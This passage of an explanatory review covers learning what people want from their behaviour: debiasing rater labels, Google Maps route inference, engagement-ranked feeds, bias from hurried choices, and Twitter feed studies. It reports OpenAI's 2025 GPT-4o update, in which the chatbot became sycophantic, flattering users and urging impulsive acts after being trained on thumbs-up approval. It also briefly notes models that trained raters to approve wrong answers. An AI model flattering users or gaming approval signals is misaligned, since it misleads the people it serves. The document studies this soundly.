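| β varied by comparison | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of β did as badly as 1, as expected if a fixed β only rescales the scores. Varying β works because it lets one label outweigh three. On a single question, the unbiased answer wins if its label has more than three times the β of the labels against it. With the settings above, $D$ values of 0.9 and 0.1 easily meet this condition, but values of 0.6 and 0.4 give β values of 0.27 and 0.73, a ratio of only about 2.7.

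The researchers used no human raters in this test and simulated the biased labels by marking the biased answer as the preferred one. Every error was therefore a textbook bias, and every question had a known better answer. The judge's verdicts were usually wrong for some biases, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the verdicts. After this calibration, the judge identified the more biased answer 82% of the time.

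The benefit depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. Compared with a fixed β, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. When one label defeats three because the judge discounts the majority, the result reflects the judge's assessment more than the raters'. That is welcome in the Linda problem, but harder to defend when raters disagree about whether a chatbot should take sides on a celebrity's character, because no answer to that question is the unbiased one. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running experiments have found errors.

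A simpler approach would be to ask raters how confident they are and give hesitant answers less weight. AISI lists this among its open problems. Results from Wen and colleagues suggest a difficulty, because their readers approved more wrong answers with full confidence after the model was trained than before. Weighting by confidence would have given those errors more influence.

Other researchers use human distortions instead of removing them. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds prospect theory into the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* describes a successor called humanline, by Sijia Liu, Niklas Muennighoff and Ethayarajh. They noticed that training on a model's own fresh answers distorts probabilities much as people do. They reproduced this distortion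 in cheaper training on a fixed set of answers by unevenly limiting how far each step can change the model's predictions. They also regularly updated the earlier version of the model that training uses for comparison.

With the cheap method alone, the model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's about 15% of the time. Adding humanline raised this to about 25%, roughly the same as with the expensive method. But a reward model scored these answers, and the researchers present prospect theory as only one possible explanation for the improvement. The result concerns training efficiency and doesn't show that humanline infers more accurately what raters want.

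In 2025, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence people to choose as the assumed model predicts, instead of changing the model to fit people. If this works, the model becomes more accurate without any change to its formula. But raters may learn to apply the researchers' criterion instead of their own, and their ratings would then fit the model well without showing what they cared about.

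Leon Lang and Patrick Forré proposed in 2025 to model what the rater believes, applying to ratings the idea behind the student and the food trucks. A rater might run three tests on two programs, see both pass, and pick the one that is easier to read, although it has a hidden fault. An ordinary reward model will then raise its score for programs with that fault. If a learner's model of the rater includes the belief that both programs worked, it will infer only that the rater likes readable code. But the learner also needs an accurate model of which faults the rater could have found in the time available. If it wrongly assumes that the rater saw the fault, it will infer that the rater doesn't mind it.

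## Observations of products that learn from their users

Unlike paid raters, who know that somebody will treat their choices as judgements, people who use a navigation app, a social network or a chatbot are mostly trying to get something done. The company behind the product uses their behaviour to infer what they want. It has far more data than a laboratory could collect, but nobody assigned these users a goal, so it has to compare its inferences with other things that users do or say rather than with a known answer.

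### Matching the routes that drivers take

The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust knew of in August 2026 was in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024) fit a reward function with 360 million parameters to about 110 million trips. Nearly all the parameters belong to a part of the model that gives every stretch of road its own reward. A small neural network adds a score based on features such as predicted travel time, road surface and speed limit.

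The researchers had a practical reason to infer rewards instead of copying drivers' turns. The reward for a stretch of road doesn't depend on the driver's destination, so a computer can calculate it once, store it, and quickly search for the best route to any destination. A copied policy would need separate instructions for every combination of location and destination.

Barnes and colleagues measured route quality by counting how often the model's best route exactly matched the driver's. An average drive covered about 100 stretches of road, and a difference on even one counted as a failure.

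| Method, for driving worldwide | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% |
| Fastest route, with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns | 42.8% |
| Learned reward function | 49.6% |

The rise from 42.8% to 49.6% is a relative improvement of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested only in a smaller set of cities, the improvement was about 24%. The paper reports this range as a "16–24% improvement in route quality". A less strict measure, the overlap between the recommended route and the one the driver took, rose only from 69% to 72% for driving.

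The choice of behavioural model made little difference. In the test cities, a method that considers only the best route matched at most 48.5% of drives, while the Boltzmann model matched 49.9% and maximum entropy 50.1%. The researchers' own method, which weighs many possible routes for the first few turns and assumes the best route after that, matched 50.3%. They suggest that people may plan this way, but a lead of 0.2 percentage points over maximum entropy is weak evidence of how drivers think.

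A learned reward can also reflect an error in the data rather than a preference. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch. The reward corrected the map error and led to the right recommendation, but it was unrelated to how much anyone liked the road.

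A road that people take only out of habit would also receive a high reward. Suppose 100 commuters make the same trip and none cares about scenery. Sixty take road A out of habit, and 40 take road B, which is five minutes faster. A model that recommends A matches 60% of the trips and one that recommends B matches 40%, so switching from B to A is a 50% improvement by the exact-match measure, even though everyone who follows the new advice arrives later. Testing the model on new trips wouldn't reveal the problem. Barnes and colleagues trained and tested on different days within the same two weeks, and most habits last longer than that.

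All the trips came from people who had navigation switched on. This may have excluded many habitual commuters, who don't need directions to work. It also means that some drivers may have taken a route because the app suggested it. Barnes and colleagues tried to remove poor routes from the data but still expect that the model learned some rewards that don't reflect what users want. A company could test for habit by recommending B to a random half of the commuters for a few weeks, then recording which road they take without directions. If many stay on B, their earlier trips on A were poor evidence of what they wanted.

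### Why more scrolling can mean less benefit

Unlike a driver with a destination, someone who opens a social media feed may have no particular goal. The companies that run feeds often rank posts by likely engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, reply or keep watching. This assumes that people engage with what they want to see.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare the company to a party host. A guest empties a bowl of crisps, and the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would be a safer guess if it had held salad.

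Their model gives the user two modes. The reflective mode gets an average value $v$ from each post until it has had enough, and after each post the probability that it wants more is $q$. The impulsive mode only reacts to the post on the screen. With probability $p$, which the paper calls moreishness, it moves on to the next post whether or not the reflective mode has had enough. Every post also takes time that the user could have spent on something worth $W$. The expected number of posts and the expected net benefit are then

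$$\text{posts} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the posts the user wants to read, and the second covers those the user reads after they've had enough. The table uses $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
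| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More compulsive | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |

A company that records only the length of visits would see almost the same success in the last two rows. If it then made the compulsive feed slightly more compulsive, raising $p$ above 0.91, the net benefit would become negative and the user would quit, because users decide in the reflective mode whether to open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a company can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. In their analysis, the company wants only to make its users happy, and the harm comes entirely from its wrong model of their behaviour.

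Moreishness isn't always harmful, because posts that are hard to stop reading may also be better. Suppose that $v$ rises with moreishness as $2 + 0.4p$, while $q$ stays at 0.9. The user's benefit then grows from 10 to 11 as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.5, but falls after that, reaching zero when visits last about 24 posts. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit only until $p$ reaches 0.5, and the company can't tell from the length of a visit whether it has passed that point.

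The model counts only the reflective mode's values as what the user really wants, which is a normative assumption like the one about the walker and the doughnut. The gap between impulse and reflection also matters outside social media. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, although its designers hope to capture the radiologists' considered judgement.

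### Training on hurried choices

If impulsive choices are a poor guide to what people want, an algorithm should be less accurate about what they want when it learns from choices they make in a hurry. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this using people's tendency to favour recommendations from members of their own group, a bias that many would disown.

Participants chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a review and the name of a stranger who recommended it. The names hinted at the strangers' race and gender, but the researchers assigned them at random, so they carried no information about the films. Some participants had five minutes, a clock that counted in milliseconds, and a warning that this was not much time. The others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

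The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank the films for the same new participants. The table shows how much more often people chose a film recommended by their own group, and how much higher the algorithms ranked those films.

| Participants | Condition | People's bias | Algorithm's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 981 from the general population | Hurried | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
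| | Unhurried | 1.4 points | about 1 place |
| 753 white men | Hurried | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |
| | Unhurried | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |

The results for the general population fit the theory well. The white men's results are harder to interpret, because neither of their own biases was statistically significant and the estimated bias was slightly smaller when they hurried. Their data are better evidence for another of Agan and colleagues' claims, that ranking can magnify a small bias. Suppose 21 films from each group are equally appealing, and an algorithm predicts that 18% of people will choose each own-group film and 17.5% will choose each of the others. Sorting by these predictions puts all 21 own-group films at the top, even though people choose them only slightly more often.

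The researchers looked for the same pattern in two Facebook algorithms: News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey, users reported thinking more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, so the researchers expected News Feed to be more biased.

Researchers asked 662 American Facebook users how much they wanted to see each post near the top of their feed. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those from friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. In India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. They detected no bias in People You May Know in either country, though the Indian estimate was imprecise.

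These audits don't isolate the effect of hurry, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, because the two algorithms differ in other ways and the researchers couldn't inspect either one. The researchers also asked how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much the user wanted to add them, so the comparison adjusts for familiarity in that product and for what users want in the other.

Agan and colleagues propose asking a small number of users what they want to see, learning which kinds of post people click on more than they value, and correcting everyone's ranking. Where no survey exists, a company could compare a quick behaviour with a slower one. For example, suppose people favour their own group by 7 points when they click and by 3 points when they comment, and that clicking contains three times as much automatic bias as commenting. The automatic part is then 6 points for clicks and 2 for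 comments, which leaves a considered preference of 1 point for their own group. But the company can't work out that ratio from the clicks and comments alone, and if clicking contains only twice as much automatic bias, the same data imply a considered preference of 1 point for the other group.

### What users say they want to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement on Twitter, now called X, with what users themselves said. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their personalised feed. Twitter chose these by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, and asked participants about both sets of tweets in random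 order.

The table shows how the tweets Twitter chose differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of how much the answers usually vary.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
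| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Engagement was somewhat useful as a guide, since users liked Twitter's selection slightly better overall, but it was misleading for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the personalised feed, so a company that judged the feed by time spent would have missed the problem with political tweets.

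Milli and colleagues then simulated a different feed by keeping only the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had seen. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

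The Twitter findings complicate the idea that bias comes from haste. Agan and colleagues found little favouritism in what Facebook users said they wanted, whereas the Twitter users asked for more of their own side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is partly deliberate. If so, a feed that follows people's considered wishes may still divide them. In another version of the feed, when a user wanted several tweets equally, the researchers favoured the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side, though the preference for less hostility was the researchers' rather than the users'.

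The simulated feed is the weakest part of the evidence, because nobody used it and it drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Users might welcome polite tweets from the other side if the pool contained more of them. Survey answers are also an indirect record of what people want, since respondents may give answers that reflect well on them. The effects on readers may be brief, too. Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Andrew Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

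### A chatbot that learned to agree

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

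A modest change in the weights of training signals could push a model towards flattery. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, while the flattering one scores 2 points higher on thumbs-up feedback. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs-up feedback has the other 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.4 points (0.8 − 0.4). If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2 points (0.8 − 0.6).

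Using thumbs-up feedback as a reward assumes that people approve of answers that are good for them, but they usually press the button long before they can know. Someone who asks whether to resign and gets enthusiastic encouragement may immediately give it a thumbs-up, which stays in the data even if the advice turns out months later to have been bad. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

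OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. This test provided little protection because it relied on thumbs-up feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it could miss the same problems as the training. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

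The case is good evidence that a company can optimise for approval and get a product it considers bad for its users. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its account, the company gives no results from removing one change at a time and calls its explanation an early assessment. It also chose what to measure and what to publish.

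OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even if users like the model. That is a sensible response to this failure, but it means the company will sometimes overrule its users' stated preferences based on its own view of what is good for them.

### When a product changes the behaviour it learns from

A flawed behavioural model can go unnoticed while people's circumstances stay the same. If an app wrongly infers a love of scenery from the commuter's habit, it will recommend the road the commuter would have taken anyway, so nobody complains. The mistake becomes visible when the app uses the same reward to recommend road A to a newcomer.

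A product can also expose the flaw when it starts rewarding behaviour it previously only recorded. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer. The buttons are therefore useful for finding faults in a model that has not trained on them, but they become less useful once training rewards approval, as with the simple tests in Wen and colleagues' study.

People who write social media posts also respond to the reward. If angry tweets reach more readers, some users will learn to write angrier tweets. These also appear in the chronological feed, so, as Milli and colleagues point out, their comparison may understate the long-term effect of ranking by engagement. The ranking also influences which accounts people discover and follow.

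Readers' choices change because they tend to start at the top of a list. In a further experiment with films, Agan and colleagues found that people favoured their own group more when they chose from a list that the biased algorithm had ranked than when the order was random. They saw a similar pattern among 104 Facebook users:

| Posts | Share from the user's own group |
|---|---|
| The ten that users most wanted to see | 44.7% |
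| The first ten that News Feed showed | 50.5% |
| The ten that users had most recently reacted to | 59.9% |

An algorithm that learns from users' reactions to posts will infer a stronger preference for their own group than they report, and part of that difference may come from the algorithm's earlier rankings. A company could remove the influence of the ranking by showing some users posts in random order and learning only from those users' reactions. But they would probably scroll just as quickly, so their reactions would still be hurried.
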